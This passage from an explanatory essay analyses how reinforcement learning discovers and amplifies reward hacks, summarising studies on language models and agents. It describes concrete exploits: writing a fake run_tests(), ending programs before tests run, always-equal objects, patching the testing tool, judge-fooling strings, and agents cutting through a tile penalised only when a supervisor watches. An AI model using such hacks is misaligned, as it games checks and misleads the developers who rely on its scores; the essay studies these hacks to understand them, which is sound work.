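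Rewards along the way have a similar effect. If each correct turn earned a small reward, training could reinforce one turn after another, and each would need about ten tries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising results in machine learning, quotes David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, describing its training as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. Its successor AlphaGo Zero found the corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years, and later replaced some with its own. An untrained network would practically never have played those sequences. The reward in Go is correct, but a faulty reward can also be given in small amounts along the way. The boat in OpenAI's race earned points for every target it hit, so it may have learned its loop round the lagoon one piece at a time.

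### Randomness, bonuses and batch size

The simplest source of exploration is the randomness with which a policy samples its actions. Developers of language models control this randomness with a temperature setting, $T$. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7 in its training runs. At that temperature, in a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the rarer token's probability falls to about 0.0014. An exploit that needs three such tokens becomes about 350 times rarer.

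The same runs also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability, which would exclude the rarer token altogether. Under such a cut-off, the policy can reach an exploit only if every token it needs is among those kept, although training on other behaviour may later make an excluded token probable enough to be sampled.

Developers can also encourage exploration by adding a reward bonus for unfamiliar situations or unusual behaviour. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes one such method, novelty search, which favours qualitatively different solutions so that training does not get stuck with a mediocre one. With a bonus for rarely visited rooms, the cleaning robot would reach the stuck sensor sooner.

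Using more rollouts per update can also help a policy reach an exploit sooner. Deng and colleagues assembled 325 training runs in which Alibaba's Qwen models solved programming problems with a known loophole. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show the function. A model could earn full reward by writing its own run_tests() that passed incorrect code. The researchers defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make onset earlier, and they suggest this was because rare hacks turned up sooner in the larger samples.

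Task order also affected onset. When training began with the problems the model already solved most often, onset came earlier than under many other orders. Four orders that Deng and colleagues designed and then selected with a simulator delayed onset by 97 percent on average, compared with four standard ones. They tentatively suggest that onset comes early in an easy-first order because the hard problems are left for the end, when correct answers are scarce and compete less with a hack the policy has already found. If so, task order affects how an exploit spreads more than how the policy finds it.

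Chance still has a large effect on the timing. When Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs of the same recipe in half, the median onset differed between the halves by 24 percent on average.

### A different kind of search: the Q*bert bug

A policy can also explore by varying its parameters instead of its single actions. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which does this, to train networks on Atari video games. In each round the program:

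1. makes 798 variants of the current network by adding random noise to its roughly 1.7 million parameters;
2. lets each variant play one game, always taking the action that its network rates highest;
3. moves the parameters towards a weighted average of the 50 best variants.

In the game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms. One of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' networks completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second round, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points. The researchers did not know why. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) reports that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of the bug after decades of play.

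This search may have found the bug because noise in the parameters changes behavior consistently throughout a game. Noise in single actions would have to produce a long sequence of odd jumps one by one, and the probability of that is again a product of small terms. The evolution strategy also needed luck. Of three five-hour runs with the same settings, the best averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, and the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Even the best network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, because slightly different starting conditions stopped it from triggering the bug.

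Better exploration may be only part of the explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the game's raw scores, whereas other researchers sometimes cap the reward for any single event. With a cap, a learner could have found the bug by chance and gained little from it.

Some software faults can be reached without a long sequence of actions. Lehman and colleagues also describe how a researcher named Feldt used simulated evolution to design a cable system that brakes aircraft as they land. He expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced solutions that seemed nearly perfect. They applied a force so large that it broke the simulator's force calculation, a fault nobody had noticed before.

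### One visit is rarely enough

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) come closest to directly testing the waiting-time account. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Other language models judged the answers and gave the reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer. Before reinforcement learning, the policy produced one of them in 19 of 174,760 attempts, or about once in 9,200, which happens to be close to the robot's initial $p$.

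Each run used 256 answers per update for 300 updates, 76,800 in total. In one run against a judge already known to be exploitable, the policy produced five worthless answers of these kinds but did not learn to exploit the judge. It reached behaviour that could have been rewarded, but too rarely for training to make that behaviour more common.

Lyu and colleagues therefore raised $p$ themselves. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones. Each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the amounts rotated between runs. They then calculated what they call exposure:

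$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per update, $p$ is the share of answers that contain the exploit, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If 4 percent of 256 answers contain an exploit string and the judge accepts it on 63 percent of problems, its exposure is $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.63$, or about 6.5 rewarded answers per update.

An exploit counted as having taken hold once its successful use had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the exploit with the highest acceptance rate would have predicted the right one in six of those runs, and choosing the one the policy produced most often would have done so in two. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore little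 help in predicting which one training will find unless somebody also measures how often the policy produces each.

The timing also fits this account, since doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. By onset, between 234 and 804 answers using each exploit had been rewarded, so the time to the first visit is only a lower bound on the time to onset. How far each rewarded answer moves the policy also matters, and exploits took hold only on hard problems, where a rewarded answer receives a larger advantage.

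Deng and colleagues report that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach onset, which seems to conflict with this. But they compared runs with different policies and training recipes, and because they set the threshold at half of all rollouts, their onset times include the time an exploit needs to spread. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits that competed within one run, under a single recipe. A starting rate can help predict which exploit appears first even if it doesn't determine when that exploit appears under another recipe. The exposure result also comes from one small model and from exploits that the researchers planted, so it may not carry over to exploits that nobody has listed.

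### Can training go beyond the base model?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits and knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers call the pretrained model the base model, and they disagree about whether reinforcement learning can get it to produce answers that it could not produce before.

Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. This is the waiting-time formula with $k$ attempts in place of $B$ rollouts.

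Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. The base models could already sample the trained models' reasoning paths, so the researchers concluded that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could add new patterns. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that more sampling cannot help a model that gives no probability to any correct answer, and that only methods such as distillation, search or tools can widen its range. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster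 and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired behaviour well.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It takes problems that the base model failed in all of 256 attempts and retests them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, but the overall pass@256 score hid this gain because the model could no longer solve other problems that the base model could. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features inside a model whose link with reasoning is indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. This is weaker support, since a feature can gain importance without enabling any answer that was impossible before.

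The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 percent chance of yielding no correct answer in 256. Training could later have amplified such rare successes, or made the separate steps more reliable until the product of their probabilities was no longer tiny. Few answers are strictly impossible for a language model, so the practical question is whether $p$ is large enough for the number of rollouts a run can generate.

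If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model already produces, at some rate, every exploit that training will find. Enough sampling before training would reveal them all, though this may take more samples than anyone can practically draw. If training instead extends the range of behavior the model can produce, a developer could sample the base model thoroughly, find no exploits, and still see a new one halfway through the run.

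This debate is about correct answers. The solution to a hard problem helps only with that problem, but a trick that makes a testing program stop early may work on every task in the environment, so each rollout on any task is another chance to find it. The policy can therefore reach a general exploit much sooner than it would solve one hard problem, even if $p$ per attempt is the same for both.

### Experiments that supplied the exploit

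Researchers studying reward hacking have often found that their models did not discover the exploits in a reasonable time. Several teams therefore supplied the missing behaviour or knowledge, which can show how much the difficulty of discovery had limited training.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment based on an arithmetic game in which the player must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. The model is meant to fill in the blank, but it can also earn the proxy reward by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The true reward checks the answer against the original problem and is not used in training.

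Researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning them first, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept every solution that earned the proxy reward, including the ones that cheated, which made up 1.2 percent of the data. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but most of them learned the exploit within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended with a hacking rate of 96 percent, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

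Khalifa and colleagues held the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks, to rule out dataset size as the cause. In the three small models they tested, hacking started later with 5 percent hacks than with 10 or 20 percent. In one of them, Llama3.2-3B, hacking rose to about 80 percent whatever the share, so the share affected only how soon it reached that level. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment with 10 percent hacking demonstrations and reports that a policy trained on the proxy reward with reinforcement learning quickly learned to exploit it.

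The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the cheating solutions, almost always rewrote the test. In the hacks the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had found an exploit unaided, changed the target and never touched the test. An honest solution also edits the file that contains the target, so this exploit was probably a small step from what the model was already doing.

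In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models descriptions of specific ways to cheat on programming tests, rather than demonstrations. The descriptions were either in the prompt or in synthetic documents (invented articles, papers and blog posts) mixed into the training text. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks vulnerable to those hacks.

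In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the design with models that anyone can download. They used two Olmo models, whose entire training process is public, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Their environment allowed three hacks: ending the program before any test runs, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, and adding a file that changes how the testing tool behaves.

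In one set of runs, the prompt contained a description of the hacks and a request not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most training settings. In another set, the prompt did not mention the hacks, but the models had first trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models named the specific hacks in 25 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models.

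Without a description of the hacks in the prompt, the original models never hacked, and the models trained on documents about the hacks did so extremely rarely. Reinforcement learning then taught both document-trained Olmo models to hack, but neither of the GPT-OSS models. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the description in the prompt, all four models learned to hack. The GPT-OSS models were evidently capable of the hacks but did not try them often enough without the description. In a further test, the smaller Olmo model learned to hack with all six versions of the prompt, and learned fastest when the prompt asked it to hack.

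A policy may never discover an exploit even when the prompt hints at it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted at the hacks in the prompt. In some runs, the model never learned to hack. When they first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as acceptable, it hacked after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. They think that both the information in the documents and the approval of hacking made it easier to learn.

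*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, studies how hacking emerges on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem includes a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The team tried many variants of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and the secure score grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest but faulty code that passed weak tests.

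EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent. Qwen could find the exploits about as well as GPT-OSS but seldom did so without being told to, which may be why reinforcement learning had so few exploits to reinforce.

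GPT-OSS was one of the models that failed to learn hacking from synthetic documents in the UK experiment, but it readily found new exploits after EleutherAI trained it on worked examples. The two experiments differ in other ways, and EleutherAI's result came from fine-tuning alone, but the contrast suggests that examples of an exploit in use raise $p$ far more than text that only describes it. Ordinary pretraining data may contain both. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily get into that data, or may already be there. A developer therefore can't assume that $p$ starts at zero, even if they haven't given the model any such text themselves.

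## How a rewarded exploit takes over the training data

An exploit with even a tiny starting probability will turn up in some batch if training goes on long enough and the probability does not shrink. When the exploit scores above average, the update makes it more probable, so the next batch tends to contain more examples of it for the next update to reinforce.

### From one episode to nearly all of them

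Suppose one of the cleaning robot's episodes ends in the room with the stuck sensor and earns 20 points, while the batch average is about 5. That episode's advantage is about +15, so the update makes the actions that led to the room more probable and ordinary cleaning slightly less probable.

As the exploit spreads, it also raises the average reward that training compares every episode with. When half of all episodes end in the exploit, the average is 12.5 points, and an ordinary episode has an advantage of −7.5. The robot cleans as well as before and still earns 5 points, but training now discourages cleaning.

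An idealised update shows how fast this can go. Write $o=p/(1-p)$ for the odds of the exploit against ordinary cleaning. Each update multiplies the odds by a constant factor:

$$o_{\text{new}}=o_{\text{old}}\times e^{\eta\Delta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Delta$ is the difference in proxy reward between the two behaviours. (The rule gives the policy that maximises expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy.) With $\eta=0.05$ and $\Delta=15$, the factor is $e^{0.75}$, so the odds slightly more than double at each update.

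| Updates | Share of episodes ending in the exploit | Expected number in a batch of 500 | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 19 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 45% | 224 | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 94% | 471 | 19.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 498 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

A chart of the average reward would show very little for the first eight updates. Eight updates later, the robot has almost stopped cleaning.

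The exploit reaches even odds after $\ln\big((1-p)/p\big)/(\eta\Delta)$ updates. For the robot's initial $p$ of 1 in 10,000, this is $9.21/0.75$, or about 12. If $p$ had been one in a million, it would be $13.8/0.75$, or about 18. An exploit that is 100 times rarer therefore needs only about six more updates to take over, while the average wait for its first visit grows from 20 updates to 2,000.

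The process is also slow to reverse. If a technician repairs the sensor after 20 updates, the exploit earns 0 points and ordinary cleaning earns 5, so each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.78. Returning to even odds then takes about 23 updates. In the first batch after the repair, only one or two of the 500 episodes would contain any ordinary cleaning for training to reinforce.

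### What sampling does to the calculation

The idealised update more than doubles the odds of the exploit even when the batch contains no example of it, but a real update uses only the episodes that the policy produced. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such updates for GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of successes in a group of answers follows a binomial distribution, and the average update is the ideal policy gradient multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the success probability. If an exploit is the only way to succeed and has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 99.9 percent of groups of eight contain no success and so do not change the policy. At a probability of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups still contain no success.

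This greatly slows early growth. If a policy's only adjustable number is the logarithm of the odds, the ordinary policy gradient changes that number by $\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$ per update on average, whereas the idealised rule changes it by $\eta\Delta$. At the robot's initial $p$, the ordinary step is about 10,000 times smaller. An exploit 100 times rarer would then take roughly 100 times as long to start growing. This is closer to what Lyu and colleagues observed, which was that doubling an exploit's exposure roughly halved its time to onset.

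GRPO partly offsets this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that a successful answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is about 10 when 1 percent of answers succeed and about 100 when 1 in 10,000 do. The average push therefore shrinks with the square root of $p$ instead of with $p$. In practice the group size limits the effect, because a single success among eight answers cannot have an advantage above 2.65.

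The claim that rarity hardly delays takeover therefore depends on counting the slow stretch, when most batches contain no exploit or only one or two, as part of discovery. Once the exploit appears in nearly every batch, its original rarity no longer matters. Other things being equal, once a policy uses the exploit in 1 percent of episodes, that share will grow at the same speed whether it started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

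### Competition from honest answers

Mroueh also works out where the process ends up if training solves each round exactly and charges the policy for its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. Writing $p_n$ for the success probability after round $n$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for that of the reference model, he finds

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

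where $\beta$ is the strength of the charge and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Under mild assumptions the success probability converges to a fixed value, which he proves is higher than $p_{\text{ref}}$. Success here means only that the checker returned 1, so the result covers accepted exploits as well as correct answers.

In this idealised version, the probability of every accepted answer to a question grows by the same factor, so exploits become more common relative to failed answers but not relative to honest correct ones. If the reference model solves a question in a quarter of its attempts and exploits the checker in 1 in 10,000, exploits will remain about 1 in 2,500 of the accepted answers however long training lasts. On a question the model cannot solve, every accepted answer is an exploit. This would help explain why exploits took hold only on hard problems in Lyu and colleagues'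 runs.

But a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so an exploit that takes hold on hard problems can spread to easy ones. Deng and colleagues' simulator includes this effect. They fitted it to real training runs and estimated how strongly a rewarded hack on one programming problem raises the probability of hacking on the others. In one of their environments, the prompt showed example tests, and code that passed only those tests still earned full reward. Much of that code was simply wrong. Clear hard-coding of the expected outputs was considerably rarer, but it came to dominate, possibly because a model can hard-code the outputs of almost any problem, whereas wrong code passes by luck. Differences like this may partly explain why Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine onset.

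### A planted word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an attempt to measure directly how an exploit grows. Prime Intellect sells AI training services, and its post ends by offering free credits to people who run similar experiments on its platform, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such work is quick and cheap. The company says one run took 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

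The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, for 100 steps with 128 responses per step. The reward combined a visible score for the task with a hidden score of 1 if the response contained a chosen word and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{reward}=(1-w)\times\text{visible score}+w\times\text{hidden score}$$

Nobody told the model about the word. Counting it requires no judgement, so the researchers could follow the exploit exactly.

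In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table gives each word's frequency before training and the number of steps until half of the stories contained it. The last column gives the number of steps calculated by assuming that every word's odds grow by about 25 percent per step, the constant rate that best fits "midnight" and "forgotten".

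| Word | Frequency before training | Steps to 50 percent | Steps at constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 28 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |

"Midnight" and "forgotten" fit the same growth factor almost perfectly, as the idealised update predicts, but two words are a weak test. The three rarest words took far longer than this rate implies. Sampling probably accounts for much of the delay, because a first batch of 128 stories would contain "midnight" twice on average but "ocean" only 0.6 times and "Tuesday" only 0.2 times. Prime Intellect also attributes the delay to an early search phase.

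The figures at the top of the table are too uncertain to support a precise law. The frequencies listed for the three rarest words match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 samples, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. With one occurrence in 640, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. The order of the three words is therefore uncertain too. The post gives a single figure for each word, with no measure of variation between runs.

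"Tuesday" may also have been slow because it fits less easily into a forest story. When training rewarded "copper", the rest of the vocabulary hardly changed, because a forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. When training rewarded "Tuesday", nine other tracked words shifted by more than 5 percentage points, including a rise of 20 points for "iron". The model seems to have moved to a different kind of story in which a weekday made sense.

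Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor for hacks" and that rare ones just take longer to appear. The experiments support this for hacks as rare as roughly 1 in 640, but they did not test one as rare as the cleaning robot's. A hack that is slow enough will not appear before the run ends.

### Three phases

In runs that rewarded the word "silver", Prime Intellect describes three phases:

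- In the baseline phase, the word hardly ever appears. Nearly all responses have the same hidden score, so training has no differences to act on.
- In the fast ramp, its frequency climbs from near zero to about half over roughly 20 steps, and the variance of the hidden score rises steeply.
- After liftoff, the frequency stays above half. The variance then falls back towards zero, because nearly every response contains the word.

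In every run that hacked, the variance peaked within two steps of liftoff, when "silver" was in 34 to 58 percent of responses. This follows almost directly from the fact that a score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The ordinary policy gradient above contains the same expression. Growth is slow at the start because there are few exploits to reward, and at the end because few other responses remain to compare them with.

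### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

The "silver" prompts were requests for a short text that followed a set of rules, for example a text on the benefits of exercise with exactly five sentences and no commas. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same, but varied how many rules counted and how the visible score combined them.

| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses were hacked |
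|---|---|---|
| All rules at once | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

When the task is too hard, every response gets a visible score of about 0, and when it is too easy, every response gets 1. Either way, only the word "silver" makes one response score higher than another. At moderate difficulty, responses also differ in how well they do the task, so training can reinforce doing it well too.

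Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, strengthens this effect. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the word, which is worth 0.1 points. If all eight have the same visible score, the response with the word has an advantage of +2.65, and would have the same advantage if the word were worth 0.001 points. If the weighted visible scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.2, the word adds only about 0.4 to the advantage.

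A well-meant rule can therefore encourage hacking. The researchers added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, to see what would happen when the hack conflicted with the task. Instead, the rule made a high visible score so hard to reach that hacking became easier. A system message telling the model not to write about metals also backfired. Liftoff came at step 41 with the message, compared with step 64 without it. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it came at step 53 with the message, compared with step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely to appear from the start.

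The differences in the table may partly be chance, because the two settings of moderate difficulty are 19 steps apart, almost as large a gap as the one between the hardest setting and the nearer of the two. The overall pattern still agrees with Lyu and colleagues' result on hard problems and with Mroueh's formula, at least for tasks that are too hard.

### How fast an exploit grows once found

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the discovery of an exploit from its growth in a setting closer to real use. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on instruction following and health questions, and another language model judged the answers. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had one of four features: specific words, blessing phrases, a fixed format or self-praise.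 They defined onset as the step at which this proxy score had diverged from the judge's original score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

The model learned to hack the reward in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did not learn the exploit during the run for blessing phrases in instruction following or for the fixed format in health answers. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in those kinds of answer. In five of the six runs with hacking, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps after onset.

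The idealised update ignores whether answers with the feature also tend to do the task well, which may explain part of the difference in onset. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps. Self-praise occurred mostly in worse answers. In its two runs, its odds of appearing in a good answer were only 0.53 and 0.57 times its odds of appearing in a bad one, and it had the latest onsets, at steps 478 and 460. Features that occurred about equally often in good and bad answers had onsets between steps 68 and 116. A harmless-looking habit that accompanies good work can thus become more common before the policy gains anything from the bonus itself. This is only a correlation across six runs, but the mechanism is plausible.

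Only the fixed format in instruction following spread slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the format in 66 percent of attempts and each of the others in at least 95 percent. Raising the format's share from 20 to 30 percent took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. They conclude that the difficulty of producing the format limited the speed. Under the idealised update, a larger bonus would produce faster growth, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which may also have cancelled much of the difference.

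### Errors that a visit corrects and errors that it confirms

The way an exploit takes over the training data resembles a process that usually corrects errors in reinforcement learning. Many methods train a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow an action. Suppose the robot estimates that a corridor leads to 20 points when it really leads to 5, and all the sensors work. The robot enters the corridor because of the high estimate, the episode earns 5 points, and training lowers the estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback. An agent that favours actions with high estimates collects the data needed to correct estimates that are too high.

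The robot goes to the stuck sensor just as it went to the corridor, but this time the episode does earn 20 proxy points. An estimate of 20 therefore predicts the proxy reward correctly, and if the robot had started with an estimate of 0, the true value of cleaning nothing, training would have raised it to 20. Each visit supplies only the proxy reward, so it can correct an error in the robot's prediction of the proxy but not an error in the proxy itself. Further visits make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true reward.

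Even the correction of value estimates can fail. Q-learning, a common method, does not wait to see the total reward of an episode. It moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

which is the immediate reward $r$ plus the highest current estimate in the next situation $s'$, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If the estimate for the next situation is wrong, the update copies the mistake, however often the agent repeats the step.

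Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven situations. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf and receives a reward. Each leaf gets fewer visits than the root, so the estimates at the leaves improve slowly, and meanwhile their errors spread up the tree. Because the network shares parameters between situations, an update based on a wrong leaf estimate can also spoil estimates that were already right. Training from the leaves upwards avoids most of this.

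Kumar and colleagues gave the algorithm every possible step in small environments where they could calculate the correct values, so missing data could not explain a failure. In a problem with only one step per episode, errors shrank where the policy went most often, until learning finished after about 25 rounds. With Q-learning's kind of update, errors tended to grow for long periods in the situations the policy visited most. They also prove that in some environments with $2^H$ situations, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with $H$, even though the network can represent the correct values almost perfectly.

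Their remedy gives less weight to steps whose targets are probably wrong. On ten robot tasks and several manipulation tasks, it reached a final success rate 50 percent higher than a standard method's. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), by the same researchers, cites an earlier result in which Q-learning seemed to work best on data spread evenly over all situations and actions, rather than on the policy's own data. None of this helps with the stuck sensor, because the remedy takes the reward function as given. GRPO avoids the problem with value estimates because it compares each answer with scores it has just observed, but it is no better protected than Q-learning against a wrong score.

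### Behaviour that scores too low

By contrast, episodes whose rewards are too low can become rare in the training data. Cleaning the room whose sensor always reads "dirty" earns the robot 0 points instead of 5. Suppose the robot initially does this in 20 percent of episodes. Each idealised update multiplies the odds that it goes there by about 0.78, so after 20 updates a batch of 500 episodes contains fewer than one visit on average. The whole run, however long, contains only about 500 visits, more than nine in ten of them in the first ten updates. The over-rewarded room with the stuck sensor eventually supplies almost 500 episodes in every batch.

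A developer who examines only the latest rollouts will therefore see plenty of behaviour that scores too high and almost none that scores too low. The earliest logs, if anyone kept them, contain examples of behaviour that scores too low, but behaviour that was rare from the start may not appear even there.

A related imbalance arises even when the reward is right on average but varies by chance. Denrell and March (2001) named it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. In an example from *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), people return to restaurants they liked, so they eventually notice if the first good meal was a fluke, but they avoid a restaurant that served them one bad meal, so they never find out if it is usually good.

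*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains when a bad first impression leads to fewer visits instead of none. In its example, each try of an option has a random payoff with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive and only once more otherwise. After the further tries, a first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3, because a single further try has little weight. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59 percent of learners end with an average below zero, although all of them calculated it correctly. The bias fades if sampling continues for long enough.

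More visits would correct the low estimate of the restaurant that the hot stove effect produces, but they would not correct a reward error. The robot would keep getting zeros in the room whose sensor always reads "dirty", so to find the error, somebody has to inspect the room as well as send the robot there.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes learners stay longer with options that really are poor. In reinforcement learning, a lower learning rate would likewise keep abandoned behaviour in the data for longer and slow an exploit's takeover of the data.

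### Settling too early

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report that agents can settle on a bad behaviour before they have tried a better one. They converted small grid-world games designed for safety research into text. Each game has an observed reward, which training uses, and some also have a hidden reward for what the designers wanted. They used GRPO, with groups of four attempts, to train four Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

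One game is a simplified boat race. The agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is meant to complete laps. All the trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In another game, a short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short path. The 14-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

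Çağatan and Zhao attribute both results to early competence. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settled on that behaviour and never sampled the safe policy. Several changes failed to help:

- Scoring single steps instead of whole attempts made no difference, since there were no safe attempts to credit.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe behaviour but did not prevent it.
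- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two had no effect.
- A small bonus for randomness had no effect on these games, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

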